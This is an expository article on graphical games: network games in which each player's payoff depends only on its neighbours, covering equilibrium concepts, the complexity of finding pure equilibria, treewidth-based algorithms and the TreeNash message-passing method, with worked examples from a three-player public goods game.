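# Graphical games: strategic interaction on networks where each player's payoff depends only on its neighbours

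## What a graphical game is

A graphical game is a model in which players sit on a network and each player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. Kearns, Littman and Singh (2001) introduced it in *Graphical Models for Game Theory* as a compact way to write down games with many players. Economists, operations researchers and computer scientists have since taken it up. *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) calls it a natural model of large populations in which each player deals directly with only a few others.

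The examples in the 2001 paper include salespeople competing with those in adjoining regions, employees dealing with their supervisors and staff, and computers sharing work with adjacent machines on a network. No player's payoff depends directly on the actions of players who aren't its neighbours. Yet a change at one end of the network can alter what players at the other end should do, and much of the theory concerns how local payoffs produce these distant effects.

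### Games, strategies and equilibrium

A game in this sense consists of players, each with a set of actions and a payoff function. The payoff function assigns a number to every action profile, which is a combination of one action per player. The players all choose once, at the same time, and each prefers a higher payoff.

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action. When anyone randomises, the relevant payoff is the expected payoff, which is the average of a player's payoffs over all action profiles, weighted by each profile's probability. Players randomise independently, so the probability of a profile is the product of the probabilities of the players' individual actions.

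A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would give the player a higher expected payoff against what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two players might still gain by changing strategies together, and the outcome may be bad for every player. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

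Exact equilibrium is demanding, and most results about large games use an approximate version. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its expected payoff by more than ε by changing its own strategy. ε means little without a fixed payoff scale, since a gain of 0.1 is large if payoffs run from 0 to 1 and trivial if they run to a million. *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) follows the standard practice of keeping all payoffs between 0 and 1. On that scale, ε = 0 means exact equilibrium, while at ε = 1 every combination of strategies qualifies, because no player can gain more than 1.

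A stricter notion is the well-supported ε-equilibrium, in which every action a player uses with positive probability must have an expected payoff within ε of the player's best action. Every well-supported ε-equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium, but the converse is false. Suppose one action pays 1, another pays 0, and a player picks the worse one a tenth of the time. The player earns 0.9 on average, which meets the requirement for a 0.1-Nash equilibrium. But the worse action pays 1 less than the best, so the profile is well-supported only if ε is at least 1.

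For two-player games the gap matters less than it might seem, because one can quickly construct a well-supported ε-equilibrium from any ε²/8-Nash equilibrium, as Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) showed in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*. Getting a well-supported 0.1-equilibrium this way requires starting from a 0.00125-Nash equilibrium.

Blum, Shelton and Koller (2006), in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, warn that an approximate equilibrium may not be near any exact one. A small ε limits how much players could gain by deviating, but not how far their strategies are from equilibrium strategies.

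### One small table per player

The normal form, the standard way to write down a game, lists every player's payoff at every action profile. With n players and m actions each, there are m^n profiles, so the list contains n·m^n numbers.

A graphical game replaces this list with a graph and n local payoff tables. The graph has one vertex per player, and an edge joins two players who are neighbours. Player i's table has an entry for each combination of actions by i and its neighbours, and the actions of everyone else do not appear in it. Ahunbay and colleagues state the requirement precisely: if two action profiles agree on what i and its neighbours do, then i's payoff must be the same in both, however much the profiles differ elsewhere. The number of neighbours a player has is its degree. (Formulas in this literature need some care, because Kearns and colleagues count a player as a member of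 its own neighbourhood, so their k is the degree plus one.)

One player can affect another without being affected in return. A factory's discharge may affect a town downstream, for example, while nothing the town does affects the factory. Directed graphical games represent this one-way influence with arrows. Deligkas and colleagues draw an arrow from j to i when j's action affects i's payoff, so a player's in-degree is the number of others who affect it. Jiang and Safari (2010), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, use the same convention and treat the undirected game as the special case in which every arrow is matched by one in the opposite direction. Lampis and Lu (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, draw arrows from a player to those it depends on, so out-degree in their paper corresponds to in-degree in the other two.

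Any game can be written as a graphical game on the complete graph, where every player is joined to every other and each local table is the player's full table from the normal form. Adding an edge to a valid graph keeps it valid but lengthens some tables with repeated entries. The best graph to use is therefore the sparsest valid one, which has an edge between two players only if a change in one's action, with everyone else's held fixed, can change the other's payoff. Kearns (2007) observes in the textbook chapter *Graphical Games* that the representation is useful only when this graph is considerably sparser than the complete one.

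Nash's existence theorem carries over for much the same reason. Copying each local table's entries across all the possible actions of the players who are not neighbours turns a graphical game into an ordinary finite game with the same players, actions and payoffs. That game has an equilibrium, which is also an equilibrium of the graphical game. Kearns and colleagues call their definitions "entirely representational" for this reason. The argument does not help find the equilibrium, since the expanded tables may be far too large to write out. How hard it is to compute an equilibrium from the graph and local tables is a separate question.

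The saving in space is easy to count. If no player has in-degree above d, a local table needs at most m^(d+1) entries, one for each combination of actions by the player and its d neighbours. The whole game then takes at most n·m^(d+1) numbers, which grows in proportion to n when d stays fixed. With two actions and three neighbours per player the comparison looks like this:

| Players | Numbers in the local tables | Numbers in the normal form |
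|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | 10,240 |
| 20 | 320 | about 21 million |
| 100 | 1,600 | about 1.3 × 10^32 |
| 200 | 3,200 | about 3.2 × 10^62 |

No computer could store the normal form for 100 players, and the local tables would fit on a few sheets of paper.

Blum and colleagues give a more detailed example, which they credit to Vickrey and Koller. Landowners hold plots on both sides of a road, and each decides whether to build a factory, a residential neighbourhood or a shopping mall. Nobody wants to put houses beside a factory, so owners care what is built to the north, to the south and across the road, but they don't care about plots further away. Each owner's payoff table therefore has at most 3^4 = 81 entries, however long the road is. With ten plots on each side, a full table would need about 3.5 billion entries for every owner.

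A graphical game is compact only if every player has few neighbours. Consider a star of 100 players with two actions each, in which one hub is joined to all the others. Each of the 99 outer players needs a payoff table of four numbers, while the hub needs one of 2^100. Kearns therefore recommends the model for situations where each player is subject to a small number of strong influences. He contrasts it with congestion games, where a player such as a driver is subject to a large number of weak ones. Mean-field games are the limiting case of many weak influences, with an infinite population.

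### Three players and a shared good

A game with three players illustrates most of the ideas that follow. Players A, B and C are on a path with B in the middle, so B is a neighbour of both A and C, but A and C are not neighbours. Each player chooses whether to provide a shared good. A player gains 1 if it or any neighbour provides the good, however many of them do, and loses 0.5 if it provides the good itself.

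| | No neighbour provides | At least one neighbour provides |
|---|---|---|
| Player provides | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Player holds back | 0 | 1 |

Economists call this the best-shot public goods game, because the largest contribution within reach matters, not the total. Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues (2006), in *Network Games*, present it with a general cost c between 0 and 1, and suggest that the action could represent acquiring information or getting vaccinated. Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2021), in *Solving Graph-based Public Good Games with Tree Search and Imitation Learning*, write the same payoffs as three cases: 1 − c for a player who provides, 1 for a player who doesn't provide but has a neighbour who does, and 0 for a player when neither they nor any neighbour provides. Each player would prefer a neighbour to provide, but would rather provide than go without.

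In the graphical representation, A's payoff table has four numbers (A's two actions times B's two), C's has four, and B's has eight. The total is 16, compared with 24 for the normal form, though the saving hardly matters with only three players. The formula n·m^(d+1) also gives 24 here because it counts a table as large as B's for every player.

Expected payoffs can be computed from the same small tables. If A provides with probability p and C with probability q, then B expects 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) from holding back and 0.5 from providing. At p = q = 0.2, holding back is worth 0.36, so B should provide. Approximate equilibrium is just as easy to check. If all three hold back, each gets 0 and could get 0.5 by providing, so the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.5 but not for any smaller ε. If all three provide, each gets 0.5 and could get 1 by stopping, so the possible gain is again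 0.5.

If B's action is fixed, A's action cannot affect C's payoff, and C's action cannot affect A's. But suppose C learns that A is certain to provide. B can then use A's good, so it has no reason to provide. Since B is C's only neighbour, C does best to provide for itself. If A were instead certain to hold back, B might have to provide, and C could use B's good. What C should do therefore depends on A, although A's action does not appear in C's table.

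Players in a graphical game can influence others beyond their neighbours, even though payoffs are local. A player's best response depends only on what its neighbours do, as Jiang and Safari note. But equilibrium requires all the best responses to hold at once, and Kearns points out that this takes coordination across the whole population, because two players with a common neighbour influence each other through their effect on that neighbour's payoff. Everyone moves at the same time, so this influence comes from which combinations of actions are consistent with one another, and no messages are needed. It also depends on players being able to work out what their neighbours' neighbours will do, and the graphical-games literature has mostly assumed that everyone knows the network and the payoffs. Galeotti and colleagues drop that assumption and study players who know how many neighbours they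 will have, but not how many those neighbours have.

### The analogy with Bayesian networks

Part of the idea came from Bayesian networks, a tool from statistics and machine learning for describing many random variables at once. Each variable is a vertex, and a small table gives its probabilities for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. Kearns and colleagues note that a graphical game can represent any game, and a Bayesian network any joint distribution, if the graph is complete, and that both save an exponential amount of space if every vertex has few neighbours. Having few neighbours does not seem to be enough to make the computations easy in either case, and trees are the first class of graphs known to make them easy in both fields.

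The tables in a graphical game mean something different from those in a Bayesian network. Kearns describes the interactions in a Bayesian network as stochastic and those in a graphical game as strategic. Multiplying a Bayesian network's tables together gives exactly one joint probability distribution. Payoff tables describe incentives, and predicting behaviour from them requires a further assumption, such as that the players are in a Nash equilibrium. Even then, the game may have several equilibria, and the tables do not determine which one the players reach. A Bayesian network also has no directed cycles, so one can work through its variables in order, each after the ones it depends on. A graphical game on the path A, B, C has no such order, because B and C respond to each other.

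### Polymatrix games and treewidth

Polymatrix games are graphical games with even simpler payoffs. Every edge is a separate two-player game, and each player picks one action to use in all of its games. Player i's total payoff is the sum of u_ij(a_i, a_j) over its neighbours j, where u_ij is its payoff in the game with j, and a_i and a_j are the two players' actions. If each player has m actions, describing the payoffs of a player with d neighbours takes d·m² numbers instead of m^(d+1). With two actions and ten neighbours, that is 40 instead of 2,048.

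The shared-good game is not polymatrix. When B does not provide the good, it gains 1 if only A provides it and 1 if only C does. A sum over edges would therefore give B a gain of 2 when both provide it, but B gains only 1. Payoffs in which neighbours substitute for one another, or matter only in combination, need the general form.

Papers differ on whether payoffs in a graphical game must split along edges. Deligkas and colleagues treat polymatrix games as a special class, and *Graphical Potential Games* (2015) uses "graphical polymatrix game" for games whose payoffs split this way. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) instead defines a player's payoff in any "graphical game" as a sum over edges. It also puts each edge's payoff between 0 and 1, so a player with three neighbours can earn up to 3. Its ε is therefore on a different scale from an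 ε for total payoffs between 0 and 1.

The shape of the network matters as well as the payoffs. A tree is a connected network without cycles, such as the path A, B, C or a chain of command in which everyone below the top has one boss. Each edge of a tree joins two parts that affect each other only through that edge, so algorithms for graphical games usually start with trees.

Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. It is defined using overlapping groups of players, called bags, which together cover the network and are arranged in a tree. Every pair of neighbours must appear together in some bag, and the bags that contain any given player must form one connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width possible. For the path, the bags {A, B} and {B, C} are enough, so its treewidth is one,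 as it is for every tree with at least one edge. A single cycle has treewidth two, and so does the road with plots on both sides, whatever its length. The complete graph on n players has treewidth n − 1. For directed games, Jiang and Safari, as well as Lampis and Lu, ignore the arrows and take the treewidth of the underlying undirected network.

A network can have a small treewidth but a large maximum degree, or the reverse. The star with 99 outer players is a tree, so its treewidth is one, but its hub has degree 99. In a square grid, no player has more than four neighbours, but the treewidth equals the number of players along a side, so it grows with the network.

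## Equilibria without randomising: when they exist and how to find them

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium only if players may randomise. A pure equilibrium may not exist, and finding out whether one does can be very hard even when every player's payoff table is small. Jiang and Safari still think pure equilibria are attractive, because they can be easier to analyse and, since nobody has to randomise, easier to justify.

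The shared-good game on the path A, B, C has only eight action profiles, so one can check them all. A player does best to provide if no neighbour does, and to hold back otherwise. It is a pure equilibrium for B alone to provide, because B earns 0.5 and would get nothing by stopping, while A and C earn 1 and would drop to 0.5 by joining in. It is also a pure equilibrium for A and C to provide while B holds back, because A and C would each drop from 0.5 to 0 by stopping, and B would drop from 1 to 0.5 by starting.

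The other six are not. If only one end provides, the player at the other end goes without and should provide too. If B and one end provide, either could stop and use the other's good. If everybody provides or nobody does, all three want to change. (The game also has equilibria in which players randomise.)

A and C prefer the equilibrium in which B provides, which gives a total payoff of 2.5, but B prefers the one in which A and C provide, which gives a total of 2.

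### Maximal independent sets

The same reasoning works on any network. An independent set is a set of players in which no two are neighbours. It is maximal if every player outside the set has a neighbour inside it. For any cost strictly between 0 and 1, a profile of the shared-good game is a pure equilibrium exactly when its providers form a maximal independent set.

To prove this, let S be the set of providers. A player in S has no reason to stop providing exactly when none of its neighbours is in S. This holds for every player in S exactly when S is independent. A player outside S has no reason to start providing exactly when it has a neighbour in S. If S is independent, this holds for every player outside S exactly when S is maximal.

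Every network therefore has a pure equilibrium of this game, and it is easy to find one by going through the players in any order and adding each one to S unless it already has a neighbour there.

Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, found a similar pattern in a model where players choose how much to contribute. Every network has an equilibrium in which some players contribute and others free-ride, and many networks have no other kind. *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (2025) notes that the contributors in these "specialised" equilibria again form maximal independent sets.

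The total payoff can depend heavily on which set of players provides the good. In the star with 99 outer players, the hub can provide alone, for a total payoff of 99.5, or all the outer players can provide, for a total of 50.5. Bramoullé and Kranton found that specialisation can benefit society when the contributors together have many neighbours. They also found that an extra link can do harm, because it gives players better access to the good but less reason to contribute.

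The shared-good game has this property too. In two separate stars, each with a hub and three outer players, the eight players earn 7 in total if both hubs provide. If a link joins the hubs, they can't both provide in equilibrium. The best remaining equilibrium has one hub providing and the other hub's three outer players providing for themselves, which lowers the total to 6.

### Games with no pure equilibrium

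In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wants the choices to match, and the other wants them to differ. Whatever they choose, one of them would rather switch, so there is no pure equilibrium.

Jiang and Safari use a version of this game on a directed cycle. Suppose B wants to copy A, C wants to copy B, and A wants to do the opposite of C. If A chooses heads, B and C must also choose heads, but then A should choose tails. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. The game therefore has an equilibrium only with randomising, for example when every player tosses a fair coin.

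Ramezanpour, Realpe-Gomez and Zecchina (2018), in *Statistical physics approach to graphical games*, drew payoffs at random on networks where every player has two actions and the same number of neighbours. With n players, each of the 2^n profiles is an equilibrium with probability 1/2^n, so a game has one pure equilibrium on average.

The average is misleading, because the chance that any pure equilibrium exists shrinks exponentially as the network grows. Two neighbours may have payoffs that put them in a matching-pennies conflict whatever everyone else does, and one such pair rules out a pure equilibrium. Suppose each of the two has two other neighbours, with none in common. Those other neighbours' actions can combine in four ways for each player. In each case, there is a 1/4 chance that the player wants to match its partner and a 1/4 chance that it wants to differ. For the conflict to be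 unavoidable, one player must want to match in all four of its cases and the other must want to differ in all four of its own. The chance of that is 2 × (1/4)^4 × (1/4)^4, or about 1 in 33,000. Such a pair is likely only in networks with tens of thousands of players, though larger groups can conflict in the same way.

Ramezanpour and colleagues also picked a profile in advance and swapped payoffs where necessary to make it an equilibrium. They calculated that this typically produces exponentially many other pure equilibria. Switching the actions of two neighbours in the chosen profile has a fixed chance of giving another equilibrium, and a large network has many separate pairs to switch.

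### Substitutes and complements

In a network game, actions are strategic substitutes if a player has less reason to choose a high action when its neighbours do, and strategic complements if it has more. The shared-good game has substitutes, and a typical example of complements is adopting a technology that works better when neighbours have it. Galeotti and colleagues use this distinction to study how a player's position in a network affects its behaviour. *Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015) puts best-shot and coordination games in the same framework as games with continuous actions.

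A pure equilibrium always exists when actions are complements, meaning that each player's actions can be ordered so that the gain from moving to a higher one never shrinks when a neighbour moves up. One can be found by starting every player at the lowest action and letting players switch, one at a time, to their lowest best response. The first switch must be upwards, and an upward switch never lowers a neighbour's lowest best response, so no player ever moves back down. With n players and m actions each, the process ends after at most n(m − 1) switches, with every player best-responding. No other pure equilibrium gives any player a lower action. Starting from the highest actions and switching to the highest best response instead gives the highest equilibrium.

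Suppose A, B and C are considering a messaging app that costs 0.5 and is worth 1 to a player if at least one neighbour has it. If the process starts from the bottom, where nobody has the app, nobody wants to be first, so it stops at once. If it starts from the top, where everyone has the app, everyone keeps it. If A has another use for the app that is worth 1 by itself, A adopts first, then B, then C, and the equilibrium without users disappears.

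This argument fails for substitutes, because when one player moves up, its neighbours have a reason to move down. If everyone in the shared-good game starts by holding back and all respond at once, they all provide, then all stop, and repeat this forever. If players respond one at a time, the game does reach an equilibrium. A player starts to provide only if no neighbour is providing. From then on its neighbours have no reason to start, so it has no reason to stop, and no player switches more than twice.

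A pure equilibrium may not exist if benefits flow in only one direction. Suppose B can use A's good, C can use B's and A can use C's, but not the reverse. Each player then does best to provide the good exactly when the player before it does not. Three players in a cycle can't alternate between providing and not providing, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

### Equilibrium as a constraint problem

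One can treat the search for a pure equilibrium of a general graphical game as a constraint-satisfaction problem, in which the task is to give every variable a value without breaking any constraint. Each player is a variable whose possible values are its actions. Each player also has a constraint, which allows only combinations of its own and its neighbours' actions in which it is best-responding. In the path A, B, C, B's constraint allows four of the eight combinations: one in which B alone provides, and three in which B holds back and at least one end provides. The pure equilibria are exactly the profiles that satisfy every player's constraint.

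Checking a proposed solution is quick, since it takes one look at each player's table. Problems with this property form the class NP, and the hardest of them are called NP-complete. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would lead to one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-complete problem has such an algorithm.

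Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2005), in *Pure Nash Equilibria: Hard and Easy Games*, proved that deciding whether a graphical game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even if each player has at most three neighbours and at most three actions. They started from 3SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy every clause in a list. A typical clause is "x is true or y is false or z is true". 3SAT remains NP-complete even if no variable appears in more than three clauses.

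Their game has a player for every variable and every clause, and each clause player's neighbours are the players for the variables in that clause. All players choose between "true", "false" and a third action, "u". If the variable players' choices satisfy every clause, all the clause players choose "true" and everyone gets the highest payoff. If a clause is unsatisfied, its player prefers "u". Its variable players then prefer "u" as well, but once one of them chooses it, the clause player prefers "false". When no neighbouring clause player is choosing "u", the variable players prefer to go back to "true" or "false", so the players never reach a pure equilibrium. The pure equilibria therefore correspond exactly to the solutions of the 3SAT problem, and a fast test for whether a pure equilibrium exists would also be a fast test for whether the 3SAT problem has a solution.

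Deciding whether an equilibrium without randomising exists is NP-complete even when each player has only two actions, according to a 2012 theorem by Schoenebeck and Vadhan that Lampis and Lu cite. Some games, such as the shared-good game, are much easier than the general problem. But even in the shared-good game, finding the equilibrium with the fewest providers, which has the highest total payoff, is NP-hard.

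### Networks that resemble trees

On a path, an algorithm can find a pure equilibrium by adding players one at a time from one end to the other. At each step it keeps a list of the action pairs for the last two players added that are compatible with every player before the last one best-responding. Each action considered for the next player gives the middle player a neighbour's action on both sides, so the algorithm can check whether the middle player is best-responding and update the list. With m actions per player, the list never has more than m² pairs, however long the path is.

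The method extends to networks of small treewidth. The algorithm moves from bag to bag, tracking the actions of the players in each bag and of their neighbours. If Δ is the maximum degree and w is the treewidth, it considers about m^((Δ+1)w) combinations per bag. A payoff table can have m^(Δ+1) entries, so the running time grows roughly as the input size raised to the power w, which is polynomial for any fixed w.

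Gottlob and colleagues proved this using constraint satisfaction. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2006), in *Computing Pure Nash Equilibria via Markov Random Fields*, reached the same result by turning the game into a probability distribution over action profiles. A profile's weight is a product of one factor per player, which is 1 if the player is best-responding and a smaller number otherwise. A pure equilibrium exists exactly when the highest-weight profile has weight 1, so standard statistical algorithms for finding the most probable profile can decide whether there is an equilibrium. If degree and the number of actions are both bounded, the result still holds when the treewidth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of players.

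Lampis and Lu reduced the exponent from (Δ+1)w to about (2Δ/3 + 1)w. With two actions, three neighbours per player and a treewidth of 10, this reduces the number of combinations from about a trillion to about a billion. They noticed that at any point the algorithm has processed some of a player's neighbours but not others, and that it can usually track only the smaller group. Where three branches of the tree meet, each may contain a third of the neighbours, which limits the reduction in tracked neighbours to a third.

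They also found an error in a 2015 algorithm by Thomas and van Leeuwen, which seemed to remove the degree from the exponent altogether. Their counterexample has four players with two actions each. Players 1 and 4 are indifferent between their actions. If 1 and 4 act alike, 2 wants to match 3 and 3 wants to differ from 2. If 1 and 4 act differently, 2 and 3 swap aims. Either way, 2 and 3 are playing matching pennies, so no pure equilibrium exists. The algorithm processes player 1 before player 4. At that point player 1's action doesn't restrict what 2 and 3 can play, so the algorithm discards it and wrongly reports an equilibrium.

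The algorithm claimed in 2015 probably cannot be repaired. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^c, where k is a parameter, here the treewidth, n is the input size, and c is a constant that does not depend on k. Lampis and Lu proved that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is W[1]-hard when parameterised by treewidth, even if each player has only two actions. An FPT algorithm for this problem would therefore imply that FPT equals W[1], a class that contains it, which few researchers expect.

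### Which classes of network are easy

Jiang and Safari asked whether small treewidth is the only network property that makes the problem easy. In directed networks, the absence of directed cycles also makes it easy. If a player affects nobody else, one can solve the rest of the game first and then let that player best-respond. Removing the player may leave others who no longer affect anyone, so one can repeat the step. If the network has no directed cycles, this eventually removes every player. Such a game always has a pure equilibrium, which one can find by letting each player choose after those who affect it.

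Jiang and Safari studied classes of directed networks that have bounded in-degree and whose members a computer program could list. They proved that, assuming FPT and W[1] are different, one can decide in polynomial time whether games on such a class have pure equilibria if and only if the networks left after these removals have bounded treewidth. For undirected networks, the condition is that the original networks have bounded treewidth.

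The proof that all other classes are hard relies on matching pennies. Any network that survives the removals contains a directed cycle. Jiang and Safari choose payoffs that encode a hard problem, so that if the problem has no solution, the players on at least one such cycle play a version of matching pennies and the game has no pure equilibrium.

Square grids are therefore a hard class, because their treewidth grows with their size. "Hard" here means that no fast algorithm can handle every choice of payoffs on those networks. Some games on them can still be easy, and the shared-good game is as easy on a grid as on any other network. The theorem also lets the number of actions grow, so it doesn't contradict Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's result for logarithmic treewidth. Jiang and Safari used information about payoffs as well, and found further easy classes when some players have the same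 payoff function.

### Avoiding only the worst action

Another way to make the problem easier might be to require less of the players. Ahunbay and colleagues considered profiles in which nobody plays a worst response, meaning an action whose payoff is strictly lower than that of every other action. With two actions, this is the same as requiring everyone to play a best response, but with more it is much weaker.

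In general games, where any player may affect any other, deciding whether an equilibrium without randomising exists is NP-complete for any fixed number of actions when the payoffs are given as compact formulas.

Ahunbay and colleagues studied graphical games in which players have many actions and few neighbours. They required the number of actions per player, m, to be at least e(Δ² + 1), where e is about 2.718 and Δ is the maximum degree. This means at least 14 actions if the maximum degree is two, and at least 28 if it is three. With 27 actions or fewer, the network can therefore contain only paths, cycles and isolated players, and one can decide quickly whether there is a pure equilibrium. With 28 or more, the problem is NP-complete, but only because the condition then allows players to have three neighbours. The hardness proof takes Gottlob and colleagues' hard games and adds copies of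 existing actions until each player has m.

By contrast, a profile without worst responses always exists in these games. Suppose each player chooses one of its m actions uniformly at random. At most one action is strictly worst given what the others do, so each player plays a worst response with probability at most 1/m. Whether it does depends only on its own choice and its neighbours' choices, and at most Δ² other players' outcomes depend on any of those same choices. The Lovász local lemma states that it is possible to avoid every one of a set of bad events if each is unlikely enough and depends on few enough of the others. Here the condition is m ≥ e(Δ² + 1). This doesn't depend on the number of players, so the guarantee holds for networks of any size.

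A randomised algorithm by Moser and Tardos finds such a profile in polynomial time, provided worst responses are quick to identify. It starts with random actions, and as long as some player is playing a worst response, it redraws the actions of that player and its neighbours. The guarantee is weak because a player with 28 actions might still be playing the second-worst.

For general games, Ahunbay and colleagues also considered requiring only some players to do well. A randomised algorithm can quickly find a profile in which a fraction α of players choose from the top fraction β of their actions, as long as α is no larger than β. It draws random profiles until one works. If α is larger, the problem is NP-hard. So in general games with 28 actions per player, it is easy to find a profile in which 27 out of every 28 players avoid their worst action, but NP-hard to find one in which more than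 1 in 28 best-respond.

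## Message passing on trees and on networks with cycles

Every graphical game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, so the task is to find one. The method for finding pure equilibria on a path lists compatible action pairs, which is impossible when players randomise because each has a continuum of strategies. Kearns and colleagues' TreeNash algorithm handles this on trees by having each player send a neighbour a table of compatible probabilities. In the basic version every player has two actions, so one probability describes a player's strategy.

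### The tables and the return pass

Any player can serve as the root of the tree. Every other player V then has exactly one neighbour W closer to the root, and may have outer neighbours U1, ..., Uk further from it. V's branch consists of V and everyone whose route to the root goes through V. W is the only player outside the branch who affects payoffs inside it, and within the branch W affects only V's payoff. Once W's strategy is fixed, the branch is therefore a smaller game that one can solve by itself.

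TreeNash starts at the leaves and works towards the root. Each player V sends its neighbour W, one step closer to the root, a table T(w, v) with an entry for every pair of probabilities. The entry is 1 if, when W plays w, the players in V's branch have an equilibrium among themselves in which V plays v, and 0 otherwise. TreeNash checks later whether w is a good choice for W, because that also depends on players outside V's branch.

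If V has no outer neighbours, T(w, v) is 1 exactly when v is a best response to w. If V has some, each has already sent it a table. V then sets T(w, v) to 1 if there are probabilities u1, ..., uk that meet two conditions:

- T(v, ui) = 1 in the table from every outer neighbour Ui;
- v is a best response to w and u1, ..., uk together.

A combination that meets both conditions is a witness for (w, v), and V keeps a list of all witnesses for each pair. The root has no node to send a table to, so it computes a table T(z) with one entry for each of its own probabilities.

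The algorithm then works back from the root to the leaves. The root picks any z with T(z) = 1 and any witness for it, then tells each neighbour what to play and what the root itself will play. A player V who is told to play v, and that its neighbour W will play w, picks a witness for (w, v) and passes the instructions on. When the messages reach the leaves, every player has a strategy.

The result is an equilibrium because V listed a combination as a witness only after checking that v was a best response to its whole neighbourhood, and the return pass gives the neighbourhood exactly those strategies. Conversely, TreeNash can produce every equilibrium. In any equilibrium, the players with no outer neighbours are best-responding, so their tables have a 1 at the equilibrium strategies. Those strategies form a witness for the next player inward, and so on up to the root. Nash's theorem guarantees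 at least one equilibrium, so there is always an entry of 1 at the root.

Kearns and colleagues point out that the players could run the algorithm themselves, since messages pass only between neighbours. They would have to trust each other to send correct tables.

### Three players by hand

The shared-good game on the path A, B, C is small enough to solve this way on paper. Let B be the root, and let v be the probability that B provides the good. An end player gets 0.5 by providing and expects v from holding back, so A's table has three pieces:

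| Probability that B provides | Probabilities for A with an entry of 1 |
|---|---|
| v below 1/2 | u1 = 1 only |
| v exactly 1/2 | every u1 from 0 to 1 |
| v above 1/2 | u1 = 0 only |

C's table is the same, with u2 in place of u1. B gets 0.5 by providing and expects 1 − (1 − u1)(1 − u2) by holding back. B then goes through the possible values of v.

If v is below 1/2, the ends must provide with certainty, according to both tables. B then gets a payoff of 1 from holding back, so its only best response is v = 0. This is the pure equilibrium in which A and C provide. If v is above 1/2, both ends must hold back, and B's only best response is v = 1, which gives the pure equilibrium in which only B provides.

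If v = 1/2, the tables allow any u1 and u2, but B is willing to randomise only if its two actions give it the same expected payoff, which requires (1 − u1)(1 − u2) = 1/2. The solutions form a curve from u1 = 0, u2 = 1/2 to u1 = 1/2, u2 = 0, with its midpoint at u1 = u2 = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. The game therefore has two pure equilibria and infinitely many mixed ones, although B's table T(v) has an entry of 1 only at 0, 1/2 and 1.

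The curve also shows why B must store whole combinations. A and C can each provide with probability 1/2 in some equilibrium, but not in the same one. If both did so at once, B would expect 0.75 from holding back and would stop providing.

Each player's expected payoff is 0.5 in every mixed equilibrium, for a total of 1.5, compared with totals of 2.5 and 2 in the pure equilibria. Randomising is wasteful because it can result in nobody providing or in several players providing.

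### Rounding strategies to a grid

A computer can't store a table entry for every pair of real numbers, so Kearns and colleagues' practical version allows only probabilities that are multiples of some small τ. Each table then has about (1/τ)² entries. Because the grid may not contain an exact equilibrium, this version also accepts ε-best responses, whose payoff is within ε of the best. For instance, if a game's only equilibrium uses a probability of 1/3, a grid of tenths excludes it.

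In the shared-good game, a grid of tenths does not contain the point u1 = u2 ≈ 0.293, but it does contain u1 = u2 = 0.3. At that point, B's expected payoff is 0.51 from holding back and 0.5 from providing. If B randomises evenly, it gets 0.505, so it could gain only 0.005 by switching to holding back. The tolerance also adds entries of 1 to the tables. With ε = 0.05, A's table at v = 0.4 has an entry of 1 for every grid probability from 0.5 upwards, while the exact table allows only u1 = 1.

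How fine the grid must be depends on how much a player can lose when all players round their strategies to the nearest grid point. Let k be the size of the largest neighbourhood, counting the player itself, and let all payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

1. The probability of one combination of actions in a neighbourhood is a product of at most k numbers. If each moves by at most τ, the product moves by at most (2k log k)τ, as long as τ is no more than 2/(k log²(k/2)).
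2. An expected payoff is a sum over at most 2^k combinations, so it moves by at most 2^(k+1)(k log k)τ.
3. At an exact equilibrium, no other strategy pays a player more. After the move, the player's own payoff may be lower by the amount in step 2 and the alternative's may be higher by the same amount, so the most it can gain by switching is 2^(k+2)(k log k)τ.

To keep this gain below ε, it is enough to choose

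τ ≤ ε / (2^(k+2) · k log k),

as long as τ also meets the condition in step 1. The grid then has an ε-Nash equilibrium within τ of every exact equilibrium, and the tables contain it. With k = 3, ε = 0.1 and logarithms to base 2, τ is about 0.00066. That means roughly 1,500 steps between 0 and 1, and 2.3 million entries per table.

This bound is much stricter than necessary. A player's expected payoff is linear in each neighbour's probability, so moving one probability by τ changes the payoff by at most 2τ. Moving all k changes it by at most 2kτ, and the possible gain is at most 4kτ, so a spacing of ε/(4k) is enough. In the same example, τ is about 0.0083, which gives 120 steps and about 14,600 entries.

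### The cost of having many neighbours

The grid depends on the size of a neighbourhood, not the number of players, so doubling the length of a path only doubles the work. The work grows much faster with neighbourhood size. Kearns and colleagues estimated that computing one table takes time of about (1/τ)^(2k), because V has to check combinations of entries from all its neighbours' tables. They concluded that the running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and 2^k, and so in the size of the game.

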